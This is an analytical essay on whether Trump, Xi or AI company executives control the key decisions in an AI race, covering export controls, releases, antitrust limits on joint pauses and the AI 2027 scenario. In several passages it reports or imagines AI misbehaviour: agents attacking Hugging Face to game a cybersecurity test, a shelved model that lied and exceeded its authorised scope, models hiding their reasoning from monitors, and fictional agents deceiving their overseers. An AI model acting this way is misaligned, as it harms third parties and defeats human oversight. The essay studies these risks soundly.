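# Do a few national leaders control the key decisions in an AI race?

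## What the claim says and which decisions it covers

The claim is that a few national leaders, above all the president of the United States and the top leader of China, make the choices that determine how the race to build advanced AI goes. In late 2026 those two are Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The claim matters because, if it is right, the two could change the course of the race by agreeing with each other, and anyone who wants AI development to slow down needs to persuade very few people. If it is wrong, even an excellent agreement between them would change little.

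Many proposals rest on this claim. *Trump and Xi alone may have the chance to stop AI*, a column in The Age, makes it in the title. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a strong AI agreement when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China cap the number of new data centres, and likens the move to Richard Nixon's visit to China. (Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability.) The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China lead a coalition of states and are the first members of the council that governs the agreement. Others may join later, but the number of parties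 is meant to stay small so that the council can adapt quickly.

Trump holds a version of the claim. He wrote in a post that AI needs no control except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects the decisions with the most impact to be made "within the two countries, not between them", and to be guided by national and political self-interest (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). This is an objection to relying entirely on a summit, but it leaves open who makes the domestic decisions. A president or a party leader might make some of them alone.

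### What an AI race is

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to build the most capable AI first, in which each fears falling behind. They compete over frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in a race between the superpowers: the rival may win, the race may set off a war, and, whoever wins, humans may lose control of the AI.

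People disagree about who is racing whom. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) objects to the Trump administration's picture of a contest with one finish line and one victor, on the grounds that the United States and China are not on the same path. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lets each contributor define "race" and points to an article that counts five separate races between the two countries. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, saying that the existing race is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States.

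Whether the race is between states or companies affects who controls the key decisions. A head of state is a contestant in a race between states, but is closer to a regulator in a race between companies, where the contestants are chief executives.

### The decisions

An AI race involves at least six kinds of decision, and a leader who controls one kind may have little say in another. Only some of them are decisive choices, meaning that deciding differently would noticeably change the speed, safety or outcome of the race.

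The first decisions the claim covers are whether to start training a new model and how much compute to use. In the United States, companies pay for this. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. These figures show who pays for training, but not who could stop it. The largest data centres are visible from space and give off a lot of heat, as the Continuations post points out, so a government that wanted to limit training would at least be able to find them.

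Once a model exists, someone has to decide whether to release it, and the answer is rarely a simple yes or no. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers before anyone else, according to O'Brien's Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

Opening a model's weights, the parameters it acquires in training, is a separate step. Anyone can then download them, and the maker can no longer recall the model. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off later, including under orders, but an order to stop an open-weight model works only if it arrives before the weights are published.

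Chip sales affect how much compute a rival has. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of AI chips working together) in May 2025, and China had about 15 percent. Governments can influence such gaps through export controls (limits on selling goods such as AI chips abroad). The US rules on sales to China are the subject of a separate, long-running dispute.

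Another decision is which tasks armed forces hand to AI, and on whose terms. Companies have tried to influence these decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while, Segal notes, US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

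The last decision is whether to make an agreement with a rival, and whether to stay in it. Governments routinely make such agreements, so the view that a few heads of state or government make the decisive choices looks most natural here. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had wanted the governments to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it told readers not to expect a treaty. Signing an agreement is easy to attribute to leaders, but an agreement to slow down also covers training and release, where the signatories may depend on companies.

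### Four things "control" can mean

Someone who says that a leader controls a decision could mean any of these:

- Legal authority: the law gives the office the right to decide.
- Initiative: the leader can start a course of action.
- Veto: the leader can stop a course of action that others have started.
- Making a difference: another person in the same post would have chosen otherwise.

People sometimes confuse the power to veto with the power to initiate. For example, a commentator might show that a president has blocked a model and conclude that presidents set the direction of the race, but the second claim does not follow from the first.

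The events of June 2026 illustrate the gap. Anthropic trained and launched two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access, and Fortune (2026) reported that the ban extended to foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban as the first known American use of export-control powers of its kind. It added that, by Anthropic's account, the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the problem was narrow and the company had received no detailed written support for the concern. O'Brien reported that two weeks after the ban, the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed off.

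So the administration had a strong veto, but Anthropic had decided what to build and when to launch it, and the government acted on models that already existed. Although O'Brien calls the order a Trump directive, it came through the Commerce Department. A veto used by an agency is weaker evidence for the leader-centred view than one that a president personally decides to use.

A government can also have something much like a veto without legal authority, for as long as a company feels unable to refuse its requests. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol because the administration asked it to. Trump had signed an order earlier that month letting federal officials vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but the order described participation as voluntary. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, summed up the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight."

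Making a difference is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires a guess about what someone else would have done. A president could have and use the authority, the initiative and the veto, yet make no difference if every plausible rival for the office would have done the same under the same pressures. One way a leader might matter is through their beliefs. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its real state. If he is right, replacing a credulous leader with a sceptical one could change the outcome even if the AI stayed the same.

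Trump and Xi would both need the initiative to make a bargain, and a veto over their own countries' companies to keep it. Each would also have to be free to choose the bargain, so that it makes a difference who is in office. If any president facing the same rival would refuse, persuading this one is probably hopeless.

### The actors

The US president exercises power over AI mostly through executive agencies. The Commerce Department administers export controls, the Pentagon buys and uses military AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led talks with China.

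Congress writes the laws that give those agencies their powers, and it approves their budgets. The Senate must consent to a treaty by a two-thirds vote, though presidents make many international agreements without that vote.

Xi leads the Chinese Communist Party, the state and the armed forces. The Politburo, the party's top leadership group, sets general policy, and bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China write and enforce the detailed rules. Models must be registered and tested under the system Sheehan describes, whereas the American order of June 2026 relied on voluntary participation. Segal judges that the party is "in command", but grants that the interests of Chinese technology firms and the state do not always overlap.

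OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American developers, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among the leading Chinese ones. Segal treats the frontier companies as geopolitical actors in their own right because they have most of the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge of the models' strengths and weaknesses.

Chip makers supply the compute. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips for advanced AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Huawei is the main Chinese alternative. Any of these firms can become a bottleneck, and its government can forbid a sale.

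Other states have less freedom to act. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain an advantage in part of the supply chain, such as energy or talent, but Segal doubts that they can become independent of the two leaders. Even a close US ally may have to wait for access to American models. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), American officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners.

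### Three answers, and why they may not hold everywhere

The leader-centred view is that Trump, Xi and perhaps a few others make the decisive choices. A competing view is that the companies make them, by building and releasing models that governments can only react to. A third is that domestic institutions and international rivalry leave both leaders and companies little choice.

Each view suggests a different remedy. If companies make the key decisions, an agreement that leaves them out will probably fail. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and firms jointly enforce common standards. If rivalry drives the decisions, a change of leader may achieve little. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes party leaders who present AI as a contest for national survival and then cut back whatever might slow it down.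 That pattern fits the rivalry view, but it also fits leaders who choose the framing because it suits them.

The answer can differ across the six decisions. A company may initiate training, while an agency can veto release and a president decides whether to open talks with Beijing. The question "Who controls the AI race?" is therefore too vague unless it specifies which decision and which kind of control.

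The answer can also change quickly. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who could use their most powerful models. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to make that choice. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, called this a shift of power from the technology giants to the government. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, so it is disputed whether the government has a veto. Officials got involved because of the models' capabilities, and their concern grew after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding software flaws that malicious hackers could exploit.

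More capable models could keep shifting power towards governments in this way, but they could also shift it towards the companies. Segal warns that the leading labs understand their systems better than regulators do, and that a lab with superintelligence might be able to launch cyberattacks or even seize power. Long before then, a government that learns what a model can do only from the company that built it may not know when to use its veto.

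## The case that a few leaders decide

Supporters of the leader-centred view tend to make four arguments. The first two are that only two countries have much of what it takes to build frontier models, and that each gives one person the final say, which narrows the field to two people. The other two are that crises shrink the group that decides, and that governments take charge of technologies that matter for national security. These give reasons to expect the two leaders to use their authority when it matters most.

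### Two countries have most of the compute

By Segal's figures, the United States and China together had about 90 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025. A rule that both governments enforced at home would therefore cover almost all frontier training, whatever other countries wanted.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the field to narrow further, to two or three leading players. In *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that this will happen because the cost of AI clusters is rising toward hundreds of billions of dollars and companies no longer publish their key algorithms.

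The concentration of compute is good evidence that few states matter. It is weaker evidence that national leaders make the key decisions, because American companies own most of the American compute, so the people deciding could be three chief executives rather than two heads of state.

### One person has the last word in each country

The Chinese Communist Party's main decisions go through the Politburo, which had 24 members when the party last chose it in 2022, and its seven-member Standing Committee. Xi leads both and chairs several party commissions, which bring together the ministries and agencies that work on a subject and settle disputes between them.

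The most relevant of these for AI is the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Its office is the same organisation as the Cyberspace Administration of China, so the regulator answers to a body that Xi leads. The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party created in 2023, oversees research policy. In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI and called for China to become self-reliant in the technology.

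This formally gives Xi authority over every kind of decision in the race, but it is much harder to say how often he uses it. The Politburo and its Standing Committee do not publish their debates, so outsiders can rarely tell whether Xi started a policy, changed it, or accepted a text that officials had already agreed on.

An American president has less authority, partly because courts can strike down executive orders, but the president can dismiss the heads of the departments that deal with AI. Trump has also made AI policy unusually personal, most clearly in a series of posts in September 2026.

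### The guardrail posts

The posts were a reaction to a public argument about whether AI might kill everyone. The New Daily's *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'* (2026) traces the argument to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic safety researcher, who had warned that AI could drive humanity extinct in the near future. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that the heads of most major AI companies then called for slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a coordinated slowdown, independent audits of frontier models and international safeguards.

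On 13 September Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The next day he posted that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Scribner counted this as his third such pushback in three days. Trump added that his administration had already stopped AI "people" such as Amodei from doing bad things, and that it had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reported that he called the fear of an AI catastrophe a hoax in another post.

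Trump claimed a veto over the companies and declined to use it for a slowdown. His word is not strong evidence that he has such a veto, since a president has obvious reasons to look powerful. The company heads' actions are more informative. They wanted everyone to slow down together, and several of them turned to governments to arrange it, which suggests that they did not trust themselves to manage it alone. But nothing in the posts stops a single company from slowing down if it is willing to fall behind.

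Trump's reasoning also fits the rival view that competition leaves leaders little choice. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argued that restrictions would help China. A president who believes that may have the authority to slow the race but hardly feels free to use it. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the same fears that week, so either both leaders chose to continue or both felt they had to.

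Trump's control over his own side also has limits. TechSpot reports that two of his most ardent supporters, Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio and Mike Rogers in Michigan, backed moratoriums on building data centres in their states while Trump was telling protesters they were making a mistake.

### Crises shrink the group

In October 1962 John F. Kennedy handled the Cuban missile crisis with about a dozen advisers and kept the discovery of the missiles from the public for nearly a week. Legislators, allies and most of the government had little chance to influence his response. On the leader-centred view, a few leaders would also make the key decisions in an AI crisis, because it would probably be fast and secret.

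Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Secrecy excludes people as well. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. (He would not repeat this with AI, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials.)

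But the pressures that exclude everyone else can also weaken the leader's control. Rendall and colleagues warn that policymakers might have to act quickly on huge streams of AI-generated data, and might trust the AI's judgement too much. Some states might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. A president with ten minutes to respond and no independent way to check what the screen shows has little control over the decision beyond the legal authority to make it.

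During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the experts on missiles and aerial photographs worked for the government. In an AI crisis, many of the people who understand the model would work for the company that built it. So crises are a good reason to expect a small group to make the decisions, but that group may well include company executives.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a state project

The idea that governments will take over AI is older than Aschenbrenner's essay, but *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, credits him with making it mainstream. He argues partly from precedent, citing two cases in which the American government started late and then moved very fast. In late February 2020 American politicians were still playing down Covid, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions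 of dollars. The government took longer to act on the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein's letter to the president in 1939 led to little more than a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in research funding. The full programme did not start until December 1941.

He expected AI to follow the same pattern:

- Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns sombre, as models do something frightening such as hacking critical systems or helping novices make biological weapons.
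- By 2027 or 2028 the United States has a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people.
- The leading labs merge into it more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

This need not mean nationalisation. Aschenbrenner thought the labs might end up like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private firms that work closely with the Pentagon, perhaps in a joint venture with the government. His main reasons for involving the government were that a start-up cannot keep its models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

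Some of this has begun. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take equity stakes in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI*, 2026). *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as agreement with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. The same month, the government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to restrict its own.

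The kind of state project Aschenbrenner described does not yet exist. On 30 October 2026, Ackerman was still arguing for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, which would be unnecessary if the companies were already publicly owned. The forecast runs to 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong. But Aschenbrenner expected a sombre mood to come before the project, and the president calls the danger a hoax.

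Even if Aschenbrenner is right, it is unclear how much this supports the leader-centred view. He calls the government project inevitable and says the country will need it whichever administration is in office. If so, the government will take control of AI largely regardless of who is president. But he leaves open how early the government steps in and how competently it runs the project, and a president could matter a great deal through either. Stepping in two years early, for example, would leave time to secure the labs before the most dangerous models exist.

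### Who chooses in "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how the race might go. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The story is useful here because its writers had to specify who makes each decision.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. During 2027, AI agents take over most of OpenBrain's research. By September the company's safety researchers have signs, but no proof, that the newest agent, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo, and the story then splits into two endings.

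| When | The choice | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Whether to nationalise OpenBrain | The president, who defers to advisers from the tech industry and holds off |
| February 2027 | Whether to steal OpenBrain's model | The Chinese party leadership, which orders the theft |
| February 2027 | Whether to retaliate with cyberattacks | The president, who authorises them |
| July 2027 | Whether to release a cheaper model to the public | OpenBrain, which releases it |
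| October 2027 | Whether to keep using Agent-4 | A committee of company and government representatives, by 6 votes to 4 |
| Race ending, late 2027 | Whether to accept China's offer of a pause | The president, who declines after OpenBrain's leaders object |
| Slowdown ending, late 2027 | Whether to give OpenBrain most of its American rivals' compute | The president, after bargaining with the rivals' chief executives |
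| Slowdown ending, early 2028 | Whether to race China or make a deal | The president, who consults his advisers and the committee, then races |
| Both endings, 2028–29 | Whether to sign a treaty | Both governments, on terms that their AIs have worked out |

National leaders make most of the choices about the other country, but a ten-member committee makes the choice that determines the ending. AI eventually kills humanity if six members vote to keep using Agent-4, while humans stay in control if six vote to slow down. Two people changing sides would change the ending. The committee exists because the White House expanded its contract with OpenBrain, and at the time of the vote it consists of company leaders and several government employees. The story does not describe the president as a member until later, in the slowdown ending.

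This story supports "a few people decide" much more than "national leaders decide". It can only show what a group of forecasters found plausible when they wrote it, and they have since changed one of the assumptions that made the committee so important. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several American companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. In that scenario, one committee's vote to slow down could achieve little unless someone could make the other companies slow down too.

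The same team's 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, gives governments a much larger role. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The team would prefer this future but does not predict that the two leaders will choose it.

### Deciding or only approving

The president in *AI 2027* has plenty of authority but very little information. A staffer sets out his options on nationalisation in a memo. When he worries about the AIs' loyalty, OpenBrain tells him that extensive tests have found them fully obedient, which is false. In the race ending, a later model, Agent-5, makes sure the committee never sees evidence that would lead it to stop.

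Real leaders have a milder form of this problem. They also have wars, budgets and elections to deal with, so they can give AI only a small share of their time. They cannot test a model themselves, so they depend on officials, who depend on what companies disclose. By the time a proposal reaches a leader, other people have usually decided which options to include. For instance, in April 1961 Kennedy approved an invasion of Cuba that the CIA had begun planning under his predecessor. It failed within three days. Kennedy was responsible for the invasion, but he had not designed it and had no good way to judge whether it would work.

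A defender of the leader-centred view can reply that choosing advisers and approving options is itself control. In the missile crisis the following year, Kennedy again relied on others for the facts, and several advisers favoured air strikes, but he chose a naval blockade. The president in *AI 2027* could have guessed what advisers from the tech industry would say about nationalising a tech company. Leaders also influence papers they never read, because officials avoid proposing what they expect their leader to reject. An official who saw Trump's posts in September 2026 would have hesitated to draft a plan for a slowdown.

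I think this reply is right about many ordinary decisions.

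## The case that AI companies decide

National leaders can only approve or reject options that exist, and in AI, companies have created most of them. Since 2022, the events that sped up the race have usually started inside a company, and governments have reacted months later. This is the main evidence that executives, boards, investors and researchers set the pace.

### Who moved first

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but its executives had kept it from the public, partly because they worried about the company's reputation. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's executives declared a "code red", and in February 2023 they announced a rival called Bard. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which backs OpenAI, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". No government had asked for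 either chatbot, and regulation came later. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and President Joe Biden signed his main executive order on AI that October.

It is less clear how much OpenAI's choice to release ChatGPT mattered. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it. Two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew it after three days of criticism. Someone else would probably have launched a popular chatbot before long, so OpenAI may have brought the race forward by only a few months.

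In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder Liang Wenfeng, released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring some releases forward. Xi invited Liang to a meeting with entrepreneurs that February, after R1 came out. Beijing could presumably have stopped the release but did not.

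Companies also made the large spending commitments. Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate at the White House the day after R1 came out, but none of the money was to come from the US government. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and an Abu Dhabi fund said they would invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Early in 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, and Google's parent company Alphabet expected at least $175 billion. Commitments this large are hard to reverse because a company that has ordered years' worth of chips and power needs better models to pay for them. A board that approves the spending therefore also makes a later slowdown more expensive.

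Even a small company can make an irreversible decision by releasing a model's weights. In September 2023 the French start-up Mistral published its first model by posting a download link on social media. Meta had already released Llama 2, Alibaba and DeepSeek published strong open models in China, and OpenAI followed in August 2025, after Altman had said it was "on the wrong side of history" on open models. Each company chose which model to release and when, though governments mostly encouraged these releases. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured open models, and France resisted strict European rules that could have hurt Mistral.

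### Choosing to hold back

Executives also decide what to withhold. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and reported what it had done. Withholding it was a real sacrifice, because OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But the sacrifice was brief, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

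Companies have also paused training. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI employees are now debating a larger decision, whether to release future frontier models or even train them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They described employees who no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements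 could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even at a cost, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Anthropic's point is also a problem for the leader-centred view. A government that controls only releases would miss a company using an unreleased model to build the next one, or an unreleased model breaking out of a test.

The employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety, so a company is not always a single decision-maker. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed how power can be divided inside a company. The board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Researchers with other job offers can have something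 close to a veto, though in this case they used it to keep their chief executive, not to slow anything down.

### What companies know first

Companies discover what a model can do during training and internal testing, often months before anyone outside has access to it. They then choose what to disclose, and officials can hardly ask about abilities they don't know exist. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The public has seen little of what these models have produced. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results.

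This advantage would matter even if a government had every legal power it wanted. Government review of models does not remove it as long as reviewers depend on the developer for access and explanations. Companies also have a reason to say little, because Anthropic's warning about Mythos helped draw officials into decisions about access.

But executives can know more than the government and still not know enough about their own models. Mills' sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company telling them to. An executive may therefore approve a model based on a misleading test, much as a president may approve a misleading memo.

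Outside inspectors could narrow the gap. Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including desks, badges and company laptops, along with the right to publish what they find. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Without such penalties, an evaluator can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but the company still decides what to do about it.

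### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the leading companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

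His plan has three steps. Each company admits embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

The heads of four leading developers may agree on slowing down, but they usually say that a company that slows by itself loses its place and achieves little else. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". Felstead adds that a well-known open letter asked for a six-month pause in 2023 and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab stopped. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees,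 some very senior, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). Their statement also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

AI companies that agree to slow down together might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal without hearing any justification. A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be promising each other not to develop or sell products.

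Felstead shows how the legal risk depends on the design. Under one proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides on its own under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, but still risky. A formal pact is the riskiest. The parts that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove to a court that an agreement exists.

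Safety may not be a good defence in an antitrust case either. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and even winning could take years.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the public exchange six days earlier was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one to begin. Hanley and Rao (2026) called Amodei's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI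 Frontier*. An American waiver would not resolve the legal question in Europe, because the EU abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

Competition law is less of an obstacle to slowing down than the companies sometimes imply. Even the subscribers who sued accept that each company may slow down alone. When executives say that they cannot, they mostly mean that they are unwilling to accept the commercial losses. But because of competition law, the companies cannot reliably slow down together without the government. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at defined thresholds, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

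### What the companies depend on

Companies also need chips, electricity, building permits and, in some cases, government contracts, all of which officials can affect. For example, export rules apply to Nvidia's chip sales. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests limiting AI companies' access to the electricity and water that data centres use (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Such measures work slowly. A refused permit can prevent a data centre from opening in two years' time, but it has no effect on a model that a company is already training elsewhere.

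Several executives want the government to have more direct powers. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares their proposals. Amodei wants an agency that can block a model's release, like the one that certifies aircraft. Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, and Altman wants an international forum led by the United States. These requests are another sign that the executives do not feel in control of the race, though strict rules may also suit the companies already ahead. According to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026), the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's essay would concentrate power with Anthropic.

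Amodei believes a company can still pull its rivals in a safer direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. The commitment to embed evaluators gives his view some support. Within a day, OpenAI promised to match it, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry, so the government followed a company's lead.

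However, admitting evaluators barely slows a company down. There is much less evidence that rivals copy restraint that would delay them significantly. OpenAI sped up Google in 2022 by releasing one product, but when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its competitors did not have to wait. Any leading developer can therefore speed up the race, but nearly all of them would have to hold back to slow it.

### A handful of executives

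One could object that the company view merely replaces Trump and Xi with Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk, and it is close to the leader-centred view on how many people matter. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about Amodei's plan, saying it would let "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" set the limits.

However, a president can ask Congress for a law that binds every American developer, while a chief executive can bind only their own company. Boards can dismiss most chief executives, staff can quit, and investors can refuse to fund them. If companies make the decisions, someone who wants a slowdown would also have to persuade more people, including the heads of Chinese companies, who were not part of the exchange in September.

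That exchange roughly tested whether persuading a few executives is enough. Within a day, four of them publicly agreed that development should slow down. Two months later, Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation that would limit how fast everyone could develop AI.

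## The case that institutions and rivalry decide

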